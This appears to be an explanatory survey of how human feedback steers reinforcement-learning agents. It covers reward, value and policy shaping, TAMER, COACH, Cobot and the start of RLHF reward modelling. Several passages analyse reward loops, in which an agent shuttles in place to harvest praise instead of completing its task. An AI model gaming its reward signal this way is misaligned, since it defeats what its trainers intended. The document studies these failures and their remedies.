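# Human feedback as a reward signal: why it became the usual way to steer learning agents, and how much control it gives

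## Where human feedback can enter a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. In the classic setting, a programmer writes the rule that produces this number. That works for a board game, where a win can earn 1 and a loss −1. It works much less well for a tidy room or a helpful answer, which most people recognise at once but hardly anyone can write down as a formula. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let people teach an agent directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces this idea to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child.

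The best-known way to turn human feedback into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Usually, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Comparisons are so common that many people treat RLHF as another name for learning from preferences, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. But a person's feedback, such as "that was wrong", could also influence an agent at points other than the reward. The popularity of using feedback as a reward is not evidence that this gives people the most control.

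### A robot in a corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot's *state* is the cell it is in, and its *actions* are moving one cell left or right. The *reward function* gives a reward of 10 when the robot enters the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. In cell 3, for example, it might move right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and the policy is the set of probabilities for the possible next pieces.

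Agents generally count later reward for less than immediate reward. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, so that the total the agent tries to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ near 0 the agent is shortsighted; with γ near 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Let γ be 0.9. A robot that always moves right then expects 10 from cell 4, 9 from cell 3 (0 now, plus 0.9 times 10), 8.1 from cell 2 and 7.29 from cell 1. These figures are the *values* of the states. A value function can also rate actions, and then it usually carries the letter Q. In cell 3 the action "right" has Q = 9, while "left" has Q = 7.29, because it leads to cell 2 and wastes two moves.

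Much of what follows depends on the difference between reward and value. Reward is what the agent receives now, while value is an estimate of all the reward it will receive from now on. For example, moving right from cell 3 has a reward of zero but a value of 9.

At the start the robot knows none of these values. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each move:

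Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the state that follows, and α the size of the correction; the maximum runs over the actions open to the agent in s′. Suppose all estimates begin at 0 and α is 0.5. When the robot first reaches the dock by chance, its estimate for "right" in cell 4 rises to 5. The estimate for cell 3 doesn't change until the next run, when it rises to 2.25. If the robot walks straight to the dock each time, the effect moves back one cell per run. This delay hardly matters in a corridor, but it matters a great deal in chess, where every move but the last earns nothing.

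A person watching the robot could tell it in cell 1 that "right" is correct. Knox and Stone (2010) build on this difference in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe task reward as flawless, since it defines the task, but poor in information. Human feedback is richer because the trainer already has an idea of where an action leads, but it is flawed because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

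### Four points of entry

Najar and Chetouani describe learning as a chain. The agent uses rewards to compute values, derives a policy from the values, and uses the policy to make each decision. Some algorithms skip the values and adjust the policy directly from reward. Human feedback can enter at the rewards, the values, the policy or the decision. In the formulas below, H(s, a) is the number that a person's judgement assigns to action a in state s, and β is a weight. Designers often shrink this weight so that the person's influence fades as the agent gains its own experience. Knox and Stone, for instance, multiplied it by 0.98 after every practice run, which halves it in about 34 runs.

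The first link is the reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a)

This is *reward shaping*, in which the agent treats human approval as extra task reward. If the person rates "right" in cell 3 as +1 and β is 1, the value of that move rises from 9 to 10. Cell 2 then rises from 8.1 to 9 and cell 1 from 7.29 to 8.1, because both lead to the praised move. A reward added in one place thus changes the value of every state from which the agent can get there. This can also change which policy is best. If β is 3 and the praise arrives every time, going straight from cell 3 to the dock is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Stepping right, stepping back and stepping right again forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy under the new reward never docks. Najar and Chetouani call such loops "positive circuits" and regard them as inherent in reward shaping, whatever the source of the extra reward.

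At the second link, feedback changes the value estimate:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

The sum looks the same, but the person's judgement is interpreted differently. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that if feedback is read as reward, the trainer is rating only the agent's current decision, while if it is read as value, the rating also includes a forecast of what will follow. On the value reading, a +1 for "right" in cell 3 immediately raises the estimate from 9 to 10, and the agent has no reason to add future praise because the trainer has already taken the future into account. The two readings are the same when γ is 0, because the agent then ignores the future. People can also guide the agent's value estimates with general rules. For example, a programmer can require the value of a certain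 action to be at least 1 whenever some condition holds.

The third link is the policy. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, argued that a trainer who says "right" or "wrong" is making a claim about which action is best, and that converting the claim into a reward only muddies it. Their method builds a second policy from the labels and multiplies the two:

π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

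The policy π_R comes from the agent's own experience with reward, π_F comes from the feedback, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the products until they sum to 1. To get π_F, Griffith and colleagues assume that each label is correct with some probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a best one is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

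In cell 3, the robot moves right with probability 0.6. The trainer has twice labelled that move correct and has not commented on the other, and C is 0.8. The formula gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Multiplying the two policies and rescaling gives a probability of 0.96 for moving right. If the trainer had labelled moves at random, with C at 0.5, the formula would have given 0.5 for any number of labels, and the robot's policy would not have changed. The method usefully weights feedback by the trainer's reliability, but it needs an estimate of that reliability, which is hard to get with real people.

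The last link is the single decision. A person can simply override it: if the person names an action, the agent performs it, and otherwise the agent follows its policy. Where actions are quantities, such as speeds, Najar and Chetouani give a blended form,

a = k·a_agent + (1 − k)·a_person

with k between 0 and 1. When k is 0 the person decides outright. If the robot's policy calls for half a metre per second to the left, the person asks for half a metre per second to the right, and k is 0.2, the robot rolls right at 0.3. A gentler variant only narrows the list of actions from which the agent may choose. In all these cases the agent's estimates stay untouched. It learns from the override only through what happens next, for example by finding itself in the dock with a reward of 10. Control over the move is complete, then, and control over what the agent learns from it is indirect.

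These entry points overlap more than the formulas suggest. One popular technique, *action biasing*, adds βH to Q only when the agent chooses an action and leaves the stored estimates unchanged. Najar and Chetouani count it as policy shaping, although it uses the same sum as value shaping. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) uses a different list, with exploration in place of the single decision, and would classify a system that removes "bad" actions from the agent's options under exploration. Zhang and colleagues discuss the method of Griffith and colleagues under feedback as reward, although Griffith and colleagues meant it to replace that interpretation. A method's name is therefore a weak guide, and one has to check which quantity the feedback changes. The difference matters in practice because Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning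 from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, found that techniques did better the more directly they affected the choice of action.

### Raw feedback and a model of the teacher

Each of these formulas contains H, which can be obtained in two ways. The agent can put the number from each of the person's signals, such as a button press, directly into the formula and add nothing when no signal arrives. Or a designer can use the signals to train a model, usually written Ĥ, that predicts the person's feedback on any action in any state, and put the prediction into the formula instead. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, works in this second way. It adjusts Ĥ to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual feedback, then picks the action with the highest prediction.

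The main reason to use a model of human feedback is to save labour. People cannot watch every move of an agent that needs millions of moves to learn, but a decent model can use a few hundred judgements to predict approval in situations that nobody has rated. For example, approval for moving right in cells 2 and 3 may be enough to predict approval for moving right in cell 4.

The disadvantage is that the agent keeps learning from the model after the person has left. If the robot shuttles to and fro for praise, as in the earlier example, a human trainer would notice within a minute and stop pressing the button, but a fitted model goes on predicting +1 for the same move however often the robot repeats it. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, likewise observe that the trainer of a TAMER-like agent can often correct an unwanted habit during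 the session, but that habits that appear after the feedback has ended are likely to persist.

In RLHF, human feedback enters through the reward, using a fitted model called the *reward model*. There is usually no task reward, so R′ is simply Ĥ. RLHF is one example of what can be called the *reward route*, which includes any method that turns human feedback into a reward and trains the agent to maximise it, with or without a fitted model.

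### Kinds of feedback

The form of the feedback is separate from where it enters the agent. A *score* rates one piece of behaviour by itself, as with a thumbs-up or four stars out of five. A *comparison* identifies the better of two behaviours but not how good either of them is. A *correction* improves something the agent has just done, as when someone pushes a robot's arm into the right position or edits a paragraph that a language model wrote. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the whole task, whatever the agent did before. A *written comment* describes what went wrong or what to do differently.

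These kinds of feedback overlap. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, so every correction contains a comparison and an example of something better. In human-robot work, however, a "correction" may be only a negative signal for undesirable behaviour, according to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). That counts as a score under the definitions here. Written comments perhaps have the widest range of uses. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes systems that use a comment to revise an answer without any lasting change to the model, and others that train on comments so that the change lasts.

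Any kind of feedback can enter a learning agent at more than one point. If a trainer calls "go right", a designer can give the robot extra reward for obeying, raise the value it assigns to moving right, or make it move right. A designer can also turn almost any feedback into a number, though this may lose information. Metz and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies a spoken remark as positive, neutral or negative and passes on +1, 0 or −1. If the owner of a household robot complains that its way of dusting could have broken the glasses, the program passes on −1 but not the reason for the complaint.

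A less wasteful translation comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to choose what earns more reward. For demonstrations, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes this as a probability for each action that the person shows:

P(a) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s, b))

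The constant c measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and the sum runs over all available actions b. In cell 3, where the values are 9 and 7.29, a demonstrator with c = 1 would move right about 85 per cent of the time, and one with a much larger c would do so nearly always. The learner looks for a reward function that would make the choices it has seen likely. Demonstrations and corrections can therefore enter by the reward route, as scores do.

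### Three meanings of "control"

Researchers often say that human feedback gives people control over an agent. They can mean at least three things by "control", and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

*Control over learning* is the degree to which a person can directly determine what the agent learns, leaving little to the agent's own trial and error. Najar and Chetouani use this sense when they arrange teaching signals on a spectrum from exploration to control, with demonstrations at the controlling end. One suitable measure of control is information, meaning how far a single piece of feedback narrows down the reward functions the person might have in mind. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that a comparison yields at most one bit, because it has two possible answers. To single out one reward function among 64 equally likely candidates, a learner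 that relies on comparisons needs at least six on average, and more if the questions are badly chosen or the answers unreliable. A demonstration can exclude many candidates at once, since each step shows an action the person chose over all the others.

Another measure is how well the agent performs after a fixed amount of feedback, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same amount for different kinds of feedback. In the small grid worlds of *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, the allowance was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. Any such allowance relies on a guess about how much effort each kind takes to give, so minutes of human effort would be a fairer unit.

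*Fit to intent* is how closely the trained behaviour matches what people wanted. Poole and Lee call this "alignment" and separate it from "aptitude", the ability to learn a task quickly and well. They note that many studies of learning from feedback contain little analysis of alignment, so a good part of the older evidence concerns how fast agents learned much more than whether they learned the right thing. Control over learning does not guarantee fit to intent. Zhang and colleagues use the analogy of a sports coach, who usually cannot perform the athlete's routine. A coach who insisted on demonstrating every move would have a lot of control, but the athlete would learn to perform rather poorly. Judging a performance is often easier than producing one, which is one of the better reasons to collect human judgements.

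To measure how well a trained agent's behaviour fits what people intended, one can ask people to compare it with another agent's and count how often each wins. Simulated tasks allow a stricter test, in which the experimenter hides the true reward function from the agent during training and then uses it to grade the result. The score from the agent's own reward model is not a substitute, because the agent was trained to raise that score. Outside simulations, a true reward function may not exist. Metz and colleagues concede this for matters of taste, where people's preferences can be inconsistent and human judgement is about the best measure available.

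*Steerability* is whether a person can adjust one quality of the behaviour without changing the others. Win rates reveal little about it, because one answer can win a comparison even if both are far from the request, and the result does not show in which respect they missed. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures distance from the request instead of rank. It scores each text on several scales from 0 to 1, such as reading difficulty and formality. Each text is then a point, and a request to rewrite it corresponds to a move from one point to another.

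Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and a user asks for a version with a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the requested and returned scores, here about 0.22. Chang and colleagues split this error into miscalibration and side effects. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction as a share of the requested change. The text fell short by 0.1 out of 0.3, or one third. *Side effects* are the unrequested movement as a share of the total movement. Formality shifted by 0.2 and the text moved about 0.28 in total, which gives 0.71. A judge who saw the two texts but not the request might well have preferred the new one.

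The measure assumes that the model can produce the requested text. *GenCtrl* (2026) tests that assumption by estimating which outputs a user can reach from a given starting point. The results vary widely between models and tasks. A model may therefore miss its target because of its training or because the target couldn't be reached from where the user began.

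## Praise and blame used directly as reward

The simplest way to use a person's feedback is to treat it as ordinary reward. The person presses a button, the agent receives a number, and a standard learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the agent's behavior. Early systems of this kind learned some of what their trainers wanted, but they repeatedly ran into difficulty because people don't give praise the way a reward function gives reward.

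### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, where users meet in "rooms" to chat and to act by typing verbs. Cobot was a program that spent most of its time in LambdaMOO's Living Room, a busy public room. At first it only responded to users. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let it act unprompted from May 2000, as they describe in *Cobot*. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a word game in which users chime in to agree with a phrase. Users could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also counted "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals, because many users had been directing such verbs at it long before it could learn from them (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000).

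The learning algorithm used these signals as reward, crediting each one to Cobot's latest action and passing some of the credit back to earlier actions. It also kept a separate value function for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room, partly to stop a few keen trainers from deciding how Cobot treated everyone.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, called User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. For most users Cobot's policy stayed close to random, but for User M it chose roll calls with probability 0.99, in line with the rewards User M had given. When User M entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls. Another dedicated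 trainer, User S, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for User S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance.

By this measure, the training worked for the users who made the effort to train Cobot. Yet the average reward fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning would be a sign of failure. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Users' tastes changed, so jokes they enjoyed in May irritated them later. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, although Cobot had learned their preferences. The researchers concluded that average reward, which the method is meant to increase, was a poor measure of success, and perhaps the wrong one.

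### Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot's users seem to have been judging what it had already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that trainers often also use rewards to show an agent what to do next. In their study, people used rewards and punishments to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, to bake a cake.

A standard learner misinterprets a reward meant to guide its next action. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon and the trainer gives a reward that means "now pick up the bowl". The algorithm credits the reward to putting down the spoon. The trainer's intention was clear and the timing was sensible, but the trainer could communicate only through rewards, which the algorithm always treats as feedback on past actions.

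Thomaz and Breazeal then let people guide the robot separately from rewarding it. Najar and Chetouani describe this guidance as narrowing the set of actions the robot could choose from. In a second user study, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures. Thomaz and Breazeal later added a button just for encouragement, and trainers then used the reward signal less often for that purpose.

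In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also report that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned, whereas a reward function would have stayed the same. These results suggest that a trainer's numerical reward often contains several messages, and that separating them helps more than processing the number more cleverly.

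### Reward loops

Reward loops, like the one that kept the praised corridor robot from its dock, would remain a problem even if trainers only judged past actions and never made a mistake. Suppose an agent stands three steps from a door, and its trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step back. There is no other reward, the run ends at the door, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the door earns

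1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

while stepping forward and back forever earns

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The agent can do slightly better by taking two steps towards the door and then shuttling in front of it, which earns about 5.74. At one step from the door, going through earns 1 and ends the praise, whereas turning back and continuing to shuttle earns about 4.74. The best policy under this reward therefore never goes through the door, even though the trainer has rewarded only correct moves.

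One remedy is to set the discount factor to 0. The agent then compares 1 for a step forward with 0 for a step back, and walks to the door. But it no longer looks ahead, so the trainer has to consider each move's later effects when rating it.

Another remedy is to punish the step back. At −1 per step, the endless loop earns only

1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 + … = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53

which is well below 2.71. This works only if the punishment is large enough, though. For an agent one step from the door, turning back remains the better choice unless each backward step costs more than 0.71. A trainer who gives a full point for progress and takes off half a point for retreat would still end up with an agent that never leaves. And the trainer has to keep punishing for as long as the agent keeps stepping back, which Cobot's users would probably not have done.

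Designers who write reward functions in code run into such loops too. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A programmer can check the formula for loops before training, but a trainer with a button would have to avoid them while reacting to one move at a time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that if an algorithm treats feedback as reward, the trainer must take care that the feedback contains no unexpected exploits, and this limits how the trainer can teach.

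### Potential-based shaping

The formal cure came from Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. A designer first gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be minus the number of steps to the door, so that it is −3 at the start and 0 at the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step forward earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, the second earns 1.1 and the third earns 1. Stepping back from two steps away to three costs 0.7. The walk to the door now earns

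1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3

and the endless loop between the first two positions earns

(1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.81) = 3

The two totals agree because each potential is added once and subtracted once, except for the potential of the starting state. Every path from that state therefore collects the same total bonus. If the task itself gives a reward of 10 at the door, the walk is worth 8.1 more than the loop, with or without the bonus. The extra reward can only help the agent find the door sooner, by rewarding the first good step immediately.

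Potential-based shaping is safe because it cannot change which policy is best, but this also means the trainer can influence only how fast the agent learns, not what it should finally do. If human feedback is the only source of reward, as with Cobot, this method leaves the agent nothing to learn, since all policies earn the same. It also requires an unusual form of feedback. Trainers don't press a button worth 1.2 for one step and 1.1 for the next, although a designer could ask them to rate positions instead of moves and compute the differences from those ratings.

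Even then, the ratings would have to stay the same. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical result covers potentials that do not change over time, whereas the feedback in current systems shifts during training. Potentials that do change must meet separate conditions.

### TAMER and Deep TAMER

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the Knox and Stone system that fits a model of the trainer's feedback, avoids the loop in the other way. The agent considers only the predicted feedback for its next action, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. It doesn't walk back and forth in front of a door, because the step back never has the highest predicted feedback. Early tests of TAMER included the computer game Tetris.

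Knox and Stone later tried several discount factors for the human signal and found that 0 worked best. Najar and Chetouani take this to mean that the model acts more as a value function than a reward function.

People respond roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and a fast agent will have made many decisions by then. TAMER therefore divides each signal among the agent's recent actions.

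In 2018, Warnell and colleagues introduced Deep TAMER, which replaced TAMER's simpler model with a deep neural network, and applied it to the Atari game Bowling. The trained agent outperformed its trainers when they played the game themselves, which an agent that copied their play would have been unlikely to do. According to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, this confirms that trainers need not be experts at a task and that their own skill doesn't limit the agent's performance. The result is weaker evidence about control over learning, because Warnell and colleagues did not report how much feedback the agent needed, as Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

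TAMER also has a weakness, which MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first used a burst of rapid signals, which added up to a large reward, to teach it to stay near the ball, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

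This happens because a positive reward can still be lower than the model predicted. Suppose the burst had trained the model to predict a reward of 5 for staying, and the later lesson had trained it to predict 3 for moving forward. A reward of 1 for staying then lowers its estimate for staying. If that estimate falls below 3, the model will rate moving forward higher, even though the trainer meant the reward as encouragement to stay.

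### Feedback as communication

These failures would all make sense if people used rewards and punishments mainly to tell the agent which action is right. In 2015, Mark Ho and colleagues examined whether people teach with rewards and punishments to reinforce behaviour or to communicate, and their experiments favoured communication. MacGlashan and colleagues cite the paper as finding that treating people's feedback as reward often creates loops and that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) cites a later study by Ho and colleagues as behavioural evidence that trainers do not usually give feedback as a reward for the single step just taken.

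If a trainer's feedback only communicates which action is right, the same action in the same situation should always get the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green squares. The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green, alright dogs made a needless detour around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

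The participants didn't know that the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two runs each dog behaved as its label (bad, alright or good) suggested, and in the third every dog made the detour. The first step of the third run was therefore the same for everyone, but participants whose dogs had been bad gave it average feedback of 9.8, while those with alright dogs gave −18.3 and those with good dogs gave −10.8. The step drew mild praise when it was an improvement and blame otherwise. No fixed reward function that depends only on the state and the action can produce both responses.

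MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V is the average value of what the agent would do under its current policy. For the corridor robot in cell 3, moving right is worth 9 and moving left 7.29. If the robot moves right with probability 0.6, its average is about 8.32, so the advantage of moving right is about 0.68 and that of moving left about −1.03. Once it moves right 99 per cent of the time, the advantage of moving right falls to about 0.02. Praise should therefore dwindle as the agent improves, as it did with Cobot.

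The dog experiment only partly supports this idea. An alright dog that makes its usual detour is doing neither better nor worse than before, so its advantage should be zero, yet it received an average of −18.3. The theory also predicts more blame for a good dog that has got worse, but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, but not whether people compute anything close to an advantage. They may also have compared the dog with the path they had in mind.

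The idea does lead to a practical algorithm, COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". Many learning algorithms estimate the advantage of each action and then adjust the policy by that amount. COACH puts the person's feedback in place of the estimate:

change in policy parameters = α × feedback × (direction that makes the action more likely)

where α again sets the size of the correction. Positive feedback makes the recent action more probable, negative feedback makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. In contrast to TAMER, a weak reward can never count as bad news. Feedback also reaches back to earlier actions through an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of what the agent has recently done.

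On the TurtleBot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following the ball. For another, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball and then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, a method borrowed from animal training. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of COACH's designers and deliberately used the teaching strategies COACH was built for, so these trials are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare.

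Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to deep neural networks. Their agent learned tasks in the game Minecraft directly from screen images, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. They made it always perform its most probable action, although the theory calls for random sampling, because trainers can't sensibly judge an agent that keeps switching between plans. For the same reason, the agent had to respond visibly to feedback. A general drawback of live training is that part of the design has to serve the person watching.

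### Comparing the points of entry

If feedback mostly conveys information about actions, it should work best when applied close to the choice of action, and early comparisons support this. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a fitted model of human feedback with the task reward, including reward shaping, value shaping, action biasing and *control sharing*, in which the agent sometimes follows the feedback model outright and otherwise follows its own policy. Directly influencing the choice of action helped, and methods did worse the more they changed the agent's value estimates after each move.

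Najar and Chetouani explain that changing the estimates does harm because a value also reflects how close the agent is to the goal, and praise does not. Suppose a trainer praises "right" in cell 1 of the corridor, and the designer adds 3 to the stored value, raising it from 7.29 to 10.29. When the robot next updates its estimate for moving left from cell 2, it gets 0.9 × 10.29, or about 9.26. Moving right from cell 2 is worth only 8.1, so the robot now prefers to go back to cell 1, where it was praised. If the designer instead adds the 3 only when the robot is choosing an action in cell 1, the stored value stays at 7.29, and the robot still prefers to move right from cell 2.

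Griffith and colleagues went further with policy shaping, which outperformed reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing in their tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute its better results to the way it explicitly models inconsistent feedback. But the feedback in those tests came from simulated teachers, and a simulated teacher that errs at random at a steady rate fits the method's assumptions.

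Human trainers like those in the dog experiment are a harder case. If an agent starts out badly, a trainer might label a mediocre action "right" five times because it is an improvement, then say nothing more about that action once the agent gets better at the task. With a reliability of 0.8, the formula of Griffith and colleagues gives a probability of 0.999 that the mediocre action is optimal. This error can occur even when the trainer is careful, because the formula treats praise for progress as a claim about the ideal policy. Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with human trainers in 2015, and Zhang and colleagues count this as validation. Still, the size of its advantage over the other methods with real people is less certain than the simulated results suggest.

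Later work found that the ranking depends on what the trainer's signal means. Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues also compared algorithms on synthetic feedback, and that each algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumption. Zhang and colleagues add that the kind of feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions given to the trainer. A comparison that uses a single kind of teacher therefore cannot show which entry point is best.

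Shah and colleagues studied three kinds of feedback mathematically. With *reward feedback*, the trainer reports the task reward for the latest step. With *policy feedback*, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 if it doesn't. With *advantage feedback*, the trainer rates the action against the agent's current behaviour. For the corridor robot's move to the right from cell 3, the three signals would be 0, 1 and about 0.68.

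Shah and colleagues show that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1, less than a reward of 9 now, but COACH would still wait for the 10. Their corrected version, E-COACH, provably converges under all three kinds of feedback. With reward and advantage feedback, however, it is guaranteed only to reach a policy that small changes cannot improve or a flat spot in the learning process, not necessarily the best policy.

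The proof for policy feedback also helps explain reward loops. It turns the trainer's 1s and 0s into a reward function and shows that the intended policy earns the most. This holds if the trainer gives 1 for every correct action forever, which adds up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. In the door example, a trainer who kept rewarding the agent for waiting at the door would make arriving worth far more than the loop, which earns 5.26. The loop earned more because the praise stopped when the task was done. Treating verdicts as reward can therefore work if the trainer keeps giving them, but the evidence from Cobot is that people get tired or see no point in going on.

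Ideal advantage feedback poses a deeper problem for an ordinary reward maximiser such as Q-learning, because an agent's advantages always average to zero under its own policy. In cell 3, for example, 0.6 × 0.68 and 0.4 × 1.03 cancel out. A skilled agent would therefore collect no more total reward than a clumsy one, so an agent trying to maximise that total would have no incentive to become skilled. COACH avoids this problem because it uses each signal to compare actions and doesn't need the total to rise.

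However, reward and policy methods are less distinct than their names suggest. E-COACH changes the policy directly, but it credits each signal to every earlier action in the run. Shah and colleagues prove that its average update is the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising total reward. With the trainer at the door, who gives a reward of 1 for each forward step and stops at the end, E-COACH would therefore have the same incentive to loop as any other reward maximiser. Judging each action only by the feedback for that action, as TAMER does, protects an agent from loops.

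Reward shaping still appeals to people who build agents. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) asked 51 people with programming experience (three experts and 48 computer science students) to speed up learning agents in a simple robot soccer game, a chase on a large grid and a version of the video game Mario. The participants could write extra reward functions, build a simplified description of the situation, or specify which situations and actions were similar. Most of them, experts and students alike, found extra reward the most natural method. It also combined well with the similarity method, which the researchers had devised.

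The study measured what programmers find easy to use, which may explain much of why reward is such a common choice, but it provides little evidence about whether live praise should be used as reward. The participants wrote their reward functions in code, where a rule such as "reward players for spreading out across the field" applies every time, whereas a person giving live praise can get bored. Policy shaping was not among their options, and Rosenfeld and colleagues left live feedback and users who cannot program to future work.

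## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

Much of the trouble with live feedback comes from asking one person to score every move. The person gets tired, and the scores depend on how the agent has behaved recently. With comparisons, the person only has to choose the better of two behaviours, so they judge each one against the other. A reward model fitted to many of these choices then provides the numerical rewards.

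*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to two groups that independently introduced it in 2011 as "preference-based reinforcement learning". TAMER had already fitted a model to human feedback, but it used scores instead of comparisons and was applied to simpler tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues see practical benefits in learning the reward separately from training the agent, because this makes learning the reward an ordinary prediction problem, so researchers can use standard tools and test the result by itself.

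### From choices to numbers

The process begins with two samples of the agent's behaviour, such as two short video clips of a robot or two answers from a language model to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. The first answer was "Jacob Zuma", while the second named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The person comparing them preferred the second.

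The designer then fits a reward model r, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. It is often a pretrained language model in which the designer has replaced the final layer, the part that predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. Nobody tells the model the right number for any answer. The designer assumes instead that the numbers determine how often people choose one answer over another:

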